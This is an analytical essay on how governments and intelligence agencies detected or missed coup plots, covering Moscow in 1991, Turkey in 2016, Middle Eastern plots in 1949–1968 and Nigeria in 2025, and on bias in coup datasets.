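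The sentence that Gates quotes from the brief is weaker than his summary: "The danger is growing that hardliners will precipitate large-scale violence." "Growing" could describe a rise from 2% to 4% as well as one from 20% to 60%. Gates knew what the treaty deadline meant and read the sentence as an alarm, but someone without that background could have agreed with it and still expected a quiet weekend. According to Berkowitz and Richelson, the brief also reported that Alexander Yakovlev, a former adviser to Gorbachev, had warned the day before of a planned "party and state coup". That warning was much blunter, but it was a politician's public statement that the CIA was only passing on.

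### Whether it was a success

Berkowitz and Richelson argue that the declassified record vindicates the analysts. The two writers say that anyone who doubted a coup was coming had to explain why the hardliners were taking steps that required effort and carried risk, such as removing reformist officers and rehearsing troop movements into Moscow. This is a good argument for taking the danger seriously, but the same steps were consistent with martial law under Gorbachev, which the analysts had judged in November to be the most likely form of military intervention.

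Berkowitz later judged the agencies' record on the Soviet decline "generally good and sometimes outstanding". He conceded that the CIA would have needed first-hand information from the plotters to give the final warning. He added that even Gorbachev lacked such information, but did not mention Popov's note.

Berkowitz also makes the record look more uniform than it was. He attributes a warning of an attempted coup to a 1989 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of all the intelligence agencies, but his own footnote shows that the passage comes from an assessment by the CIA alone, *Rising Political Instability Under Gorbachev*. The joint estimate of November 1989 was optimistic, and the CIA dissented from it. Berkowitz began his career at the CIA, so he is hardly a neutral judge, though that doesn't make him wrong.

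Scowcroft disagreed, telling Berkowitz and Richelson that he did not recall any warning precise enough to act on. He thought that if there had been one, it was "lost in the fog" of everything else that crossed his desk. He and other officials had been in Moscow for a summit a few weeks earlier and had seen no sign of a plot, although many of the eventual plotters took part in the ceremonies.

Gates disagreed and cited three pieces of evidence that the warnings had reached top officials. The White House had set up a secret group to plan for a Soviet collapse, and in the summer of 1990 Gates had sent Bush two memos, one predicting that Gorbachev would not survive his reforms and the other urging Bush to stop criticizing Yeltsin. All three show that the structural warning had reached them, but none concerns August 1991, so Scowcroft could have read everything Gates mentions and still not have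 known that a coup was imminent.

Better warnings might not have changed American policy. The National Security Archive (2021) finds that throughout 1991 the core of that policy was to back Gorbachev and keep the Soviet Union together. Officials wanted to finish their agreements with him while he was still in power, and they distrusted Yeltsin. They also feared provoking the coup they had been warned about. Robert Blackwell, the senior intelligence officer for the Soviet Union, recalled a feeling in the administration that undermining Gorbachev would lead to "a successful coup" rather than to Yeltsin taking power.

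### Earlier alarms

By August 1991 these officials had been hearing about Gorbachev's possible overthrow for more than two years. The CIA had listed a "reactionary coup" among the possible outcomes in April 1989. Newsweek's *The CIA Called It But Nobody Listened* dates the agency's bleakest reports to soon after the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, resigned in December 1990 with a warning of dictatorship. The April papers and Popov's note followed. The agencies had also been wrong about Kabul, where they stated confidently in March 1988 that the Soviet-backed regime would not survive the withdrawal of Soviet troops. In November 1989 they had to admit in a footnote that it had survived.

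There is less evidence here than there was for Cyprus that repeated warnings made their readers less attentive, though that would have been natural. None of the officials who explained their surprise in 1991 is on record as saying that earlier false alarms had made him doubt later warnings. Scowcroft complained that the reports were too numerous and imprecise. Most of the earlier warnings were also not really false, because the analysts had usually described a risk over a year or more, and only Popov had said that a coup might come the next day.

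The case is stronger for Gorbachev. Matlock warned him while Pavlov was openly challenging him, and he defeated that challenge the next day. In April he had also defeated an attempt to remove him as Communist Party leader. If he thought the warning was about Pavlov, he had good reason by the end of that week to believe that the danger had passed and that he could handle the next one.

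## Turkey, July 2016: a tip-off on the day

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government says it had less than seven hours' warning, compared with the two months Gorbachev had before the Moscow coup, though his warning included no names. Soldiers blocked a bridge in Istanbul, aircraft bombed parliament, and rebel officers took the chief of the general staff prisoner. The attempt had collapsed by morning. The pro-government Daily Sabah's *Timeline of the July 15 Gülenist coup attempt* (2017) puts the death toll at 249.

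The government blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric who lived in the United States and had been Erdoğan's ally until about 2012. Gülen, who died in 2024, denied any role.

### The models' view of Turkey

Beger and Ward's retrospective forecast for 2016, which ranked Turkey 26th of 161 countries for any coup attempt, put it 11th for a failed one, according to Good Authority. Turkey's was the only attempt that year, so the AUC-ROC is simply the share of the other 160 countries that ranked below it:

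135 / 160 = 0.84

This is close to the 0.81 that Predictive Heuristics reports for 2007 to 2016 as a whole. But anyone using the ranking would have had to watch 25 other countries at least as closely, and none of them had a coup attempt.

Beger and Ward calculated it after the coup attempt, so nobody could have used it anyway. Neither Ulfelder's last published list, for 2015, nor Beger and Ward's own estimate for that year rated Turkey as high risk. Beger and Ward do not explain why Turkey's risk jumped in 2016. They had left out data on the armed forces, mainly because too many values were missing, and they agreed with Ulfelder that infighting among officers is hard to measure.

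### What Turkey's allies knew, in 2016 and in 1960

No public evidence shows that an allied intelligence service foresaw the attempt. Vice President Joe Biden said the United States had no foreknowledge, and the CIA's director, John Brennan, said only that the agency had known of the pressures on the Turkish government. Bezci and Borroz (2016), in *The CIA and a Turkish Coup*, infer that the CIA was probably as surprised as everyone else. The official statements are weak evidence of surprise, since Biden was unlikely to have admitted foreknowledge.

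Their better argument is that analysts had a reason not to expect a coup. Mass trials of officers between 2008 and 2011 seemed to have ended the army's power over politics. But the trials may have helped some future plotters. The Middle East Institute's *Unpacking Turkey's Failed Coup* reports that 24 of 58 officers in the Naval Forces Command were later implicated in the coup attempt, and that many had been promoted because investigations had sidelined their rivals.

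Bezci and Borroz also compare 2016 with 27 May 1960, when Turkish officers surprised the CIA by overthrowing Prime Minister Adnan Menderes. A year earlier, Turkey's defense minister, Ethem Menderes, had warned the agency that military leaders would intervene if the government's repression continued. The CIA dismissed this as "politically colored". The minister may have been hoping for American pressure on his colleagues, but the CIA should have paid more attention when he said that his own government was provoking a coup.

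A second warning reached the embassy in Ankara but not Washington. In an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, a former consular officer recalls writing a detailed report on the plotters about two years before the coup, after a Turkish-American friend heard them discuss their contacts throughout the armed forces. The consul general looked "absolutely terrified" when he read the report.

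American officials discussed assessing the Turkish army's attitude only two days before the 1960 coup. The U.S. Department of State's *364. Editorial Note* describes a meeting on 25 May at which one official wanted such an assessment. The embassy was already busy with other assessments, so the group decided to return to the subject of Turkey in about three weeks.

Even a prompt inquiry might have found little if it had relied on senior officers. Robert Amory of the CIA told the National Security Council on 31 May that young officers had planned the coup for several months and brought in senior ones only at the last moment, according to the U.S. Department of State's *366. Editorial Note*. The Americans in Lisbon made that mistake in 1974, when they talked to generals while captains were plotting.

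### The major's warning

Turkey's National Intelligence Organization (MİT) learned of the 2016 plot from Major O.K., a helicopter pilot whom the authorities identify only by his initials. *Turkish major says he notified intelligence agency of possible coup attempt*, in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes the record of his statement to prosecutors that August. He was on holiday when his battalion commander, Major Deniz Aldemir, told him to report for duty in Ankara on 15 July.

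The two men talked in Aldemir's car, with the radio turned up and O.K.'s phone switched off. Aldemir said he knew that O.K. was "from the movement". He said that he would seize MİT's chief, Hakan Fidan, by helicopter that night, that O.K. would fly with another pilot, and that a lot of blood would be shed. O.K. left the base and took a taxi to MİT's headquarters.

Aldemir had chosen the wrong man. O.K. had known Gülenists since middle school, but he said he had stopped attending their meetings after 2014.

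Plotters run this risk whenever they recruit, and it grows quickly with numbers. Suppose each person who knows of a plot has an independent 1% chance of informing on it. Artunc (2017), in *Questions abound, one year after Turkey's coup that wasn't*, gives the plotters' council 38 members. The chance that at least one of 38 people informs is

1 − 0.99³⁸ = 0.32

If the plotters must then tell 300 pilots, drivers and guards, it rises to about 95%. They therefore have good reason to tell most of these people as late as possible, so an informer among them can usually give only a late warning.

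Uludağ's *The enigma of the coup tip-off officer* takes several of the times below from the indictment of officers at the Army Aviation Command, where O.K. served. The others come from O.K.'s statement and from official and press accounts.

| Time on 15 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | O.K. arrives at MİT's headquarters |
| 4:16 p.m. | Fidan telephones General Yaşar Güler, the deputy chief of staff |
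| 5:32 p.m. | One of Fidan's deputies visits Güler |
| About 6:00 p.m. | Fidan joins General Hulusi Akar, the chief of staff, at military headquarters |
| 6:30 p.m. | Akar grounds all military aircraft |
| About 7:00 p.m. | O.K. returns to his base, wearing a hidden microphone for MİT |
| 7:05 p.m. | Akar's order reaches the air force's operations center |
| About 8:30 p.m. | Fidan leaves military headquarters |
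| About 9:00 p.m. | Officers seize Akar in his office |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Soldiers block the bridge, and jets fly low over Ankara |

Many of these times are approximate. Hürriyet Daily News alone has put the start of O.K.'s interview at 2:30, 3:00 and 3:30 p.m. in different articles. It has also reported that Fidan stayed with Akar until 10:20 p.m., which must be a mistake if officers had seized Akar by 9:00.

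Hürriyet Daily News' *Three orders to prevent the coup attempt* reconstructs Akar's three orders from his written answers to a parliamentary inquiry and from other generals' statements. He sent General Salih Zeki Çolak, the head of the land forces, to inspect the helicopter base on a pretext, with staff who could make arrests. He banned military flights throughout Turkey and sent a general to an armored division near Ankara to make sure no tanks left.

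The inspection did not stop the plotters. When O.K. got back to the base, he saw nothing unusual and reported this to his contact at MİT. Later Aldemir called him to fly at once, and he found helicopters ready and weapons and night-vision equipment laid out on a table. He slipped outside and telephoned MİT again. Hürriyet Daily News' *New details on tipoff to MİT on July 15* puts this second call at 9:36 p.m. or later, assuming that the plotters waited for the visiting generals to leave. By then Akar was a prisoner. Çolak had left the base at 9:08 and gone to military headquarters, where the plotters caught him at the entrance.

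### Whether the warning was of a coup

O.K. insists he told MİT there could be a coup. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Was the tipoff about a coup or a kidnapping?*, Fidan and Akar say he warned only of an attack on Fidan. If O.K. is right, the two men had less excuse for failing to tell Erdoğan.

The accounts differ less than they seem to. O.K. inferred a coup from the talk of bloodshed and does not claim that Aldemir mentioned one. Akar has said that he suspected a bigger plan, and Binici (2026), in *Hakan Fidan*, reports that Fidan, now foreign minister, said in a television series that he had warned Akar of this. Akar's orders support this, since confining tanks to their base is unnecessary for preventing a kidnapping by helicopter. Whether or not O.K. used the word "coup", the generals seem to have considered one possible.

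They may also have misunderstood how much time they had. According to Çolak's notes, the unauthorized flights would start at 7 p.m., but Artunc reports that O.K. gave 3 a.m. as the time of the kidnapping. If the generals expected the flights at seven and the base stayed quiet, they could have concluded that the tip was a false alarm.

Neither Fidan nor Akar told Erdoğan about the tip-off that afternoon, according to security sources quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Intelligence failure in the coup attempt?*. One source said the two men did not want to disturb the president's holiday with unconfirmed information. Erdoğan has given different times, between 8 and 9 p.m., for when he learned of the attempt, and has said his brother-in-law told him.

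### What the tip-off achieved

The warning probably disrupted the coup attempt, though it did not prevent it. According to the same security sources, the plotters had planned to begin at 3 a.m. on 16 July, but Akar's orders made them realise they might soon be exposed, so they started six hours early. Al-Monitor (2016), whose correspondent was in Ankara that night, gives the same account, citing senior officers and officials.

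Those officials had an interest in giving MİT some credit. But O.K.'s account also suggests a change of plan, since he found the base quiet and was then told to fly immediately. *Turkey's Failed Coup* argues that the rushed start made the operation chaotic and that the plotters failed to capture many important institutions as a result. Because of the rush, the coup also began on a Friday evening rather than in the middle of the night, so many people were awake to answer Erdoğan's call to resist.

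The early start can't explain the whole failure. General Ümit Dündar, the commander of the First Army, remained loyal and cleared Istanbul's airport for Erdoğan. Ömer Halisdemir, a non-commissioned officer at the Special Forces headquarters, shot the general who had come to seize it. Both men acted after the coup had begun, and they might have done the same if it had started at 3 a.m. as planned.

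The early start also left the government less time to respond. MİT had 12 hours and 40 minutes between O.K.'s arrival and the planned start, but only 6 hours and 40 minutes before the plotters seized Akar. The flight ban reached the air force 4 hours and 45 minutes after O.K. arrived, and 35 minutes after Akar ordered it. The generals were trying to check the report before acting on it. That would normally have been sensible, but some of the people receiving their orders were plotters, including Akar's own military secretary, who helped to capture him.

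In Hürriyet Daily News' *Order to remain in barracks would have outed coup bid*, Lieutenant General Zekai Aksakallı, who commanded the Special Forces, testifies that a simpler measure, confining personnel to barracks, would have exposed the plot at the outset. He says commanders routinely do this in a crisis but did not do so that day. Artunc reports that soldiers did receive such an order, so it is unclear whether one was given. A confinement order would also have alerted the plotters, as the flight ban did, but anyone who moved troops afterward would have been openly disobeying it.

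### Claims that the government knew earlier

The state had known for years that Gülenists held posts in the army. MİT had also received raw reports of possible coups before, according to Al-Monitor. Yet Akar told the inquiry that even the state's own institutions had not expected a coup, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *How did NATO's second largest army fail to see a coup coming?* MİT blamed limits on its power to spy on officers, and the army said it could not follow them outside their bases.

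MİT has since published its own chronology of the plot, which dates the decision to attempt a coup to shortly after the election of 1 November 2015, according to Haberler's *MİT, 15 Temmuz hain darbe girişimine ilişkin hazırlık sürecinin ve toplantı trafiğinin* (2026). Star's *Hain planın perde arkası* (2026) describes eight months of secret meetings in Ankara, Istanbul and Pennsylvania, where Gülen lived. If this is right, MİT failed to detect the plot, or at least to stop it, for eight months. The coup's date may have been harder to discover, since the plotters themselves learned it only on 13 July, according to Daily Sabah.

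A list of suspected Gülenists would not have helped much in finding the plotters. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Recently revealed testimony shows MİT informed about coup 7 hours beforehand* cites an Istanbul indictment in which a secret witness identified 47 colonels as members of the movement. Only two of them took part in the coup attempt. The center is an exile group sympathetic to Gülen, so it has a reason to highlight this figure. But O.K. also noticed that the plotters had not called on the people he thought were really Gülenists, and guessed that the movement was hiding them.

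Critics of the government make a much stronger claim, that it knew about the coup and let it happen or even staged it. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *15 July Erdogans Coup* (2017) points out that few troops took part and that the team sent to seize Erdoğan reached his hotel hours after he had left. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, then leader of the main opposition party, called the coup attempt "designed to fail". Critics also cite a press report that Fidan and Akar met for six hours on 14 July.

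None of this shows that the government knew. A rushed start would also explain the small force and the late arrival at the hotel. The army chief and the intelligence chief had many things to discuss, and nobody has published what they said. In the days after the coup, the authorities moved against 2,745 judges and prosecutors, which suggests they had lists ready. But a government planning a purge would have had such lists even if it knew nothing of a coup, and fear of a purge was one of the plotters' likely motives.

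Fidan's behavior that evening suggests otherwise. At about 10 p.m. he was having dinner at MİT's headquarters with the head of Turkey's religious affairs directorate and a Syrian cleric, and he mentioned a "serious" tip-off. Sözcü's *15 Temmuz gecesi Hakan Fidan'la yemek yiyen Mehmet Görmez darbeyi böyle öğrenmiş* (2017) attributes this account to a columnist close to the government. If the story is true, Fidan probably did not expect a coup to begin within the hour, though someone who wanted to look unprepared might have behaved the same way.

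Gökhan Şahin Sönmezateş, a retired brigadier general who admits leading the mission to seize Erdoğan, has made the most direct allegation. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Erdoğan's coup crackdown remade Turkey* reports that he testified in May 2026 that Akar and the heads of the armed services had joined the plot, and that Erdoğan's circle and MİT had learned of it months in advance. Sönmezateş was well placed to know about his own mission, but he could only name Akar and those around him as the most likely source of the leak.

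Other convicted officers have testified that Akar was never really a prisoner and continued to give orders that night. Akar says that he refused to lead the coup and that the plotters bound and threatened him. One of the officers, Orhan Yıkılkan, alleges that Akar went willingly to the plotters' air base after hearing a false report that they had captured Erdoğan and Fidan. If that were true, Akar would have joined a genuine coup and MİT would have given its warning to one of the plotters, but it would not show that Erdoğan knew anything in advance.

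The government's supporters dismiss all such claims. Yeni Akit's *Darbe başarısız olunca devreye soktular! İşte alçak Fetö'nün 'B' planı* (2026) quotes security sources who say the plotters prepared the story of a "controlled coup" as a plan B in case they failed.

The witnesses on both sides are hard to trust. Human rights groups reported that the authorities had tortured detained officers, which casts doubt on the early confessions. The officers who now accuse Akar are trying to overturn their convictions, and the transcripts of their latest testimony are not public. According to a UN panel cited by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, the authorities disclosed only 101 of 319 hours of surveillance footage from the plotters' air base.

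Parliament's inquiry did not resolve these questions either. Fidan and Akar answered only in writing. Turkish Minute's *Opposition lawmaker asks Turkish parliament to release unpublished report on 2016 coup* (2026) lists other requests the inquiry rejected, including those for officials' phone records and senior politicians' flight records. The inquiry's chairman submitted a report in July 2017, but opposition members said it was not the text they had been given. Parliament confirmed in June 2026 that the inquiry had produced no legally valid report, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey's parliament says 2016 coup inquiry produced no legally valid final report*.

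O.K. could at least say what MİT knew that afternoon. He later joined the agency's staff. Uludağ reports that a prosecutor asked MİT for permission to question him and got no reply. In May 2026 the court refused the defendants' request to hear his testimony.

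## Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, 1949–1968: the plots missing from the record

If Major O.K. had learned of the Turkish plot a week earlier and reported it, the authorities might have arrested the plotters before they could attempt the July 2016 coup. The case would then be missing from Powell and Thyne's data. To estimate how often governments stop plots in time, we need a list that includes the stopped plots, such as the Cline Center's.

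Of its 1,161 events, 281 were conspiracies that someone discovered and disrupted at the planning stage. The share of known events that ended before launch is therefore

281 / 1,161 = 24%

and the share of launched coups that succeeded is

472 / (472 + 408) = 54%

Taken at face value, these figures mean that governments catch about one plot in four and that plotters who act succeed slightly more than half the time. The success rate is fairly reliable, but the share of plots caught depends heavily on how hard researchers have looked for them.

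The Cline Center's earlier list, which ran to the end of 2023, had 1,000 events, of which 205 (20.5%) were conspiracies. Two revisions then added 161 events, and conspiracies made up 76 of the net increase, or 47%. According to the center's version history, 113 of the 161 additions came from searching events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and a rival dataset called Colpus. The share of conspiracies therefore rose mainly because researchers searched more lists, and the rise is not evidence about whether governments had become better at catching plotters. The center also requires at least two sources for each event, and these are harder to find for a secret plan than for an open coup attempt.

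Other compilers get quite different results. McGowan's *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) counts 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa, so plots make up 43% of the total.

### A search that ignored the existing lists

Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, tried to find out how much the standard lists leave out. Powell was partly criticizing his own work. In 2011 he and Thyne had tested for reporting bias by comparing the share of alleged coups they could confirm across regions, and found little difference. But if they and their predecessors relied on the same newspapers, they would all have missed the same events, and the comparison could not have revealed the omissions.

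Ben Hammou and colleagues chose to study Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968, a period that contains just over half of the Middle East's coups in Powell and Thyne's data. Syria was known as one of the most coup-prone states in the region, while Jordan and Saudi Arabia were known for avoiding coups.

Most compilers of coup datasets start with older lists and check each event in *The New York Times* or *Keesing's Record of World Events*, a digest of international news. Ben Hammou and colleagues finished their own list before looking at any existing dataset. They searched newspaper archives in English and Arabic for words such as "coup" and "conspiracy", and also for "arrests" and "resign", in case a report described a plot in other terms. They went through every issue of *Mideast Mirror* and *Keesing's* from the period, along with declassified CIA and British files, participants'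 memoirs, and the work of historians who specialize in the three countries. They accepted any event that met at least one existing dataset's definition, so a difference in definitions was unlikely to explain why the older lists lacked an event.

They found 62 events, and 40 of them were plots or rumors of plots:

| | Successful | Failed | Plots and rumors | Plots as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
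| Syria | 12 | 6 | 19 | 51% |
| Jordan | 0 | 2 | 12 | 86% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 | 9 | 82% |
| All three | 13 | 9 | 40 | 65% |
| Cline Center, all three | 11 | 6 | 6 | 26% |
| Center for Systemic Peace, all three | 7 | 3 | 6 | 38% |

The last two rows show what the older lists contained when Ben Hammou and colleagues made the comparison. The Cline Center's 26% is close to its worldwide figure of 24%, and a more thorough search raised it to 65%.

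Hardly any of the difference comes from coups that went ahead. All 13 successful ones were already in at least one dataset, as were most of the failures. But 31 of the 40 plots were in none. *The New York Times* or *Keesing's* had reported 15 of the 40, and earlier compilers had picked up nine of those. They had picked up none of the other 25. (These counts treat two Syrian events labeled "Plot/Failed" as plots. The study's detailed table for Syria also has one event fewer than its total.)

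We can't assume that the same proportion of plots is missing everywhere, since plots were unusually common in these three countries at the time. But Ben Hammou and colleagues suspect that many other countries are covered no better, because Western readers were more interested in these three than in much of the non-Western world.

### Two plots in Jordan, September 1951

An assassin killed King Abdullah of Jordan in July 1951, and rival factions backed different princes to succeed him. By September there were two coup plots, and neither is in any earlier dataset.

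Ali Abu Nuwar and a group of nationalist officers planned the first plot. They wanted Prince Talal on the throne because he sympathized with Arab nationalism, so they planned to bring him home from Switzerland, where he was receiving psychiatric treatment, and oust the government. Talal became king without their help, so they never had to carry out the coup. The authorities had noticed something, since they dismissed an army doctor whom Abu Nuwar had sent to fetch the prince. But Abu Nuwar kept his commission, and five years later he was chief of staff.

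In the second plot, Colonel Habis al-Majali, who commanded the Palace Guard, was to seize the palace with armed units and install Talal's brother, Prince Nayef. The government discovered the plan, and Majali lost his command.

Ben Hammou and colleagues label both events "plot", but only Nayef's is a clear case of a government catching plotters in time. Abu Nuwar's plan became unnecessary, and a main source for it is the memoir he published in 1990, almost forty years later. It was at best a partial success if we are measuring how often governments notice plots against them, and it should not count at all towards how often they stop coups that would otherwise have gone ahead.

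### Plots in Syria and Saudi Arabia

Colonel Mohammed Nasir, the commander of the Syrian air force, was murdered in 1950. British files and the memoirs of the politician Akram al-Hawrani suggest that he was ordered killed because another officer, Colonel Adib al-Shishakli, had learned that he was planning a coup with the help of the Iraqi monarchy. Anyone relying on news reports of the killing could easily have missed the plot. The story of a coup plot also gave al-Shishakli's side an excuse for the murder, and Nasir could not dispute it.

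This was one of at least five Syrian plots that year. Ben Hammou and colleagues found at least twelve in the 1950s as a whole, compared with two in the Center for Systemic Peace's data and three in the Cline Center's. The older lists had made the 1950s look much calmer than the 1960s.

The contrast is greatest for Saudi Arabia, where neither of those lists had any events. In May 1955 the authorities uncovered a plan by Egyptian-trained officers to kill several members of the royal family and declare a republic. They tried and executed the plotters, and historians of the kingdom routinely discuss the case, but *The New York Times* and *Keesing's* did not report it. CIA documents describe another plot, by soldiers, in July 1960. After the government caught a group of air force officers in November 1962, King Saud evidently suspected there were others, since he grounded the entire air force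 and had the batteries removed from his own guards' tanks.

Some newly found events are less convincing. New Zealand Press Association's *Plot Against King Saud* relays a May 1957 *New York Times* dispatch about armed cells in the Saudi capital that had allegedly planned, under Egyptian direction, to kill the king. It calls the cells' members terrorists. If they were outsiders, this was an assassination plot, not a coup plot, and earlier compilers were right to leave it out.

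### Why 65% is not a detection rate

Governments in these countries caught about two thirds of the plots against them only if all 40 recorded plots were real, all 40 ended because the government found out, and no plots went unrecorded. The second condition is false, because Abu Nuwar's plan ended for a different reason.

The first condition is doubtful because rulers invent plots. Chin (2020), in *When Are Coups Fake News?*, cites Ferdinand Marcos, who in 1972 fabricated an assassination attempt on his own defense minister as a pretext for martial law in the Philippines. Ben Hammou and colleagues mention two accusations that many observers doubted. One allowed Saddam Hussein to purge his rivals in Iraq's ruling party in 1979, and the other, Turkey's Sledgehammer case, led to the conviction of more than 300 officers. Rulers may well still be inventing plots. Burkina Faso's military rulers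 have announced several foiled coups since 2022, which Thurston, in *Enemies of the State in Burkina Faso*, describes as "real or exaggerated or fabricated".

A government's enemies invent plots too. According to Chin, Iraqi defectors spread rumors of coups against Saddam until the mid-1990s, hoping to win more American support by making him look weak, and American officials sometimes repeated the rumors.

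Nobody knows how many recorded plots are false, but many are doubtful. Chin notes that "alleged" plots slightly outnumber better-supported ones in the Center for Systemic Peace's data. Colpus, a dataset he helped compile, excludes 27 events from its coup attempts because of credible concerns that they were staged. It includes another 14 that at least one party says never happened.

King Hussein of Jordan accused Abu Nuwar, by then his chief of staff, of attempting a coup on 13 April 1957. Abu Nuwar said the king had moved first, probably with help from American intelligence, to get rid of the nationalists. Historians still disagree about who was telling the truth.

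Plots that left no record have the opposite effect on the count. In his handbook on carrying out a coup, Edward Luttwak tells conspirators to pass on information only by word of mouth. Powell and Ben Hammou cite this advice in *Mission Implausible* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), where they reject the theory that Erdoğan staged the 2016 coup attempt. One argument for the theory was that no detailed written plan had turned up, and they reply that many real conspiracies don't leave one.

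Even when a report survives, it may be too weak to use. A news agency story of March 1958, *Wave Of Executions In Saudi Arabia*, repeated claims that the kingdom had executed members of an underground movement called the Free Saudis. The agency warned that it could not check the claims and that Egypt was probably spreading rumors. Ben Hammou and colleagues list no Saudi event for that year.

Ben Hammou and colleagues may also have missed a much better documented plot. An article published by the CIA describes how King Saud sponsored a plan for a coup in Syria in 1958, but the study's table of Syrian events lists nothing between August 1957 and August 1960. The plot could be the one event missing from the table, or they may have excluded it because a foreign king was behind it. If they didn't find it, then even an exceptionally careful search overlooked a plot sponsored by a head of state.

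Statistics can't easily fill this gap. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two lists of plots, the equivalent estimate is

total plots = (plots on list A × plots on list B) / plots on both lists

Specialized sources, such as archives, memoirs and regional newspapers, mention all 40 plots, and the two Western publications mention 15 of them. The estimated total is then 40 × 15 / 15 = 40, with no plots missing, but this estimate is reliable only if appearing on one list does not make a plot more likely to appear on the other. A plot that ends in a public trial will probably be on both lists, and a plan that three officers discussed once and dropped will be on neither.

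A few assumptions show how much all this matters. Suppose we want to know what share of serious plots a government stops before launch. If C is the number of plots it really caught, and 22 coups went ahead, that share is C / (C + 22):

| Assumption | Plots really caught | Share stopped before launch |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 recorded plots were real, and the government stopped them | 40 | 65% |
| Half of the 40 were invented or abandoned | 20 | 48% |
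| Half were invented or abandoned, but the government caught another 40 that left no record | 60 | 73% |

The numbers in the second and third rows are arbitrary, but the evidence doesn't rule them out. The table also leaves out real plots that the plotters abandoned without anyone noticing. Including them would lower the share of plots that governments detect, perhaps by a lot.

Governments may also know in advance about some of the coups that go ahead. Powell and Ben Hammou point out in Small Wars Journal that a leader may let a plot proceed to catch the conspirators in the act. Compilers would record this as a failed attempt, so it would not count toward the share of plots stopped before launch, even though the government knew about it.

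A plot caught "before launch" may still have been caught late. CIA documents describe a Jordanian plot of March 1961, led by Major General Akash Zabin, that the authorities stopped as units were beginning to mobilize. The government had little more time than Turkey's did in 2016, but the Jordanian case is classified in the data as a plot and the Turkish one as an attempt.

The missing plots also change how we should judge the statistical forecasts. Powell and Thyne list no coup attempt in Saudi Arabia from 1950 to 1968. If a forecaster had rated the kingdom as high-risk throughout, every alarm would have counted as false, although Ben Hammou and colleagues found plots there in nine different years. A model trained on Powell and Thyne's data would rate similar monarchies as safe. The lack of attempts may be due partly to conditions that discourage coups and partly to security services that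 caught the plotters, but we can't separate the two using only a list of attempts.

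## Nigeria 2025 and Niger 2026: what governments knew of threats to themselves

A plot in Nigeria nearly went unrecorded in the same way. The authorities arrested a group of officers in late September 2025, and for almost four months the military called the arrests a matter of discipline. In January 2026 it finally acknowledged that it suspected the officers of plotting to overthrow President Bola Tinubu. In neighboring Niger, soldiers attacked the capital's main air base in August 2026, and no evidence has emerged that the government had any warning.

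### The informer and the colonel

Much of what outsiders know about the Nigerian case comes from Premium Times, a Nigerian newspaper that obtained about 7,400 pages of the investigators' files. The files give the prosecution's side, and neither of the two courts hearing the case seems to have reached a verdict.

Officials quoted in Premium Times' *How the Coup to Topple, Kill Tinubu Was Uncovered and Foiled* (2026) say the plot began to unravel when an officer who knew about it contacted the chief of army staff, Olufemi Oluyede. The officer feared becoming an accessory to treason if he kept quiet, according to Legit.ng's *Coup* (2026), which summarizes the same investigation. This fear was realistic, since prosecutors later charged other suspects with offences that included failure to disclose information, according to Mohammed's *30 witnesses to testify against suspected Nigerian coup plotters*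 (2026).

An interim investigation report more vaguely credits intelligence about "disgruntled elements" among soldiers and civilians, according to News Central's *Probe Reveals Colonel Behind Plot Against Tinubu*. This could be the same tip, worded to protect the informer, or the army may already have been watching some of the officers.

Investigators identified the leader as Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, a 50-year-old infantry officer. Premium Times' *How Alleged Coup Leader's Hidden Motivation Led Him Into Arrest Trap* (2026) quotes his account of his arrest on 29 September. Oluyede phoned and told him to hurry over to discuss his promotion, which he had twice failed to get, then assured him in person that he would be promoted that year. The chief of defence intelligence arrived and told Ma'aji to collect a message from his office. Oluyede gave Ma'aji $1,000, and Ma'aji followed the intelligence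 chief to the Defence Intelligence Agency, where an officer began to question him about the plot. One alleged accomplice was already in custody and another was on the run.

The agency had already detained Ma'aji overnight more than two years earlier, in 2023, on suspicion that politicians were using him to disrupt that year's elections. He says it searched his phone, found no evidence and released him with an apology. But by his own account, he was already recruiting officers for a coup around that time.

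### How far the planning had gone

The first plan was to disrupt Tinubu's inauguration on 29 May 2023, according to intelligence reports cited in Premium Times' *How Police Officer Guarding Villa Gates Scammed Alleged Coup Plotters* (2026). Ma'aji told investigators that he shelved it because he lacked money, equipment and men. After he missed promotion again in 2024, younger officers urged him to revive the plot. Investigators allege that Timipre Sylva, a former state governor and minister, then supplied nearly one billion naira through a currency dealer. Oluokun's *Alleged coup plot* (2026) reports that five men are on trial, accused of concealing Sylva's whereabouts.

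The plotters allegedly planned to kill Tinubu, his vice president and the leaders of both houses of parliament. Officers had orders to seize the presidential villa, a barracks, the armed forces complex and Abuja's airport, according to Premium Times' *Suspected Coup Plotters Planned to Truncate Buhari's Handing Over to Tinubu*. The plotters had tentatively chosen a date by the time the plot leaked, according to the newspaper's first report on the case, *Nigeria Begins Probe of Military Officers Detained for Alleged Coup Plot* (2025).

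The plotters may not have been ready, even though they had a date. Premium Times' *Coup Series Round-Up* (2026) reports that one participant came to regard Ma'aji as a "joker" because he failed to deliver what they needed to carry out the plan. Another doubted his judgment because he relied on clerics and spiritualists. The 2023 plan had collapsed without the security services intervening, and this one might have too, so the authorities may have detected a plot without preventing a coup.

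The first 16 suspects ranged from a lieutenant to a brigadier general, and 10 were majors, lieutenant colonels or colonels, according to Premium Times' *Names, Profiles of 16 Nigerian Military Officers Detained for Alleged Coup Plot* (2025). By February 2026 the authorities had arrested 40 people, including civilians.

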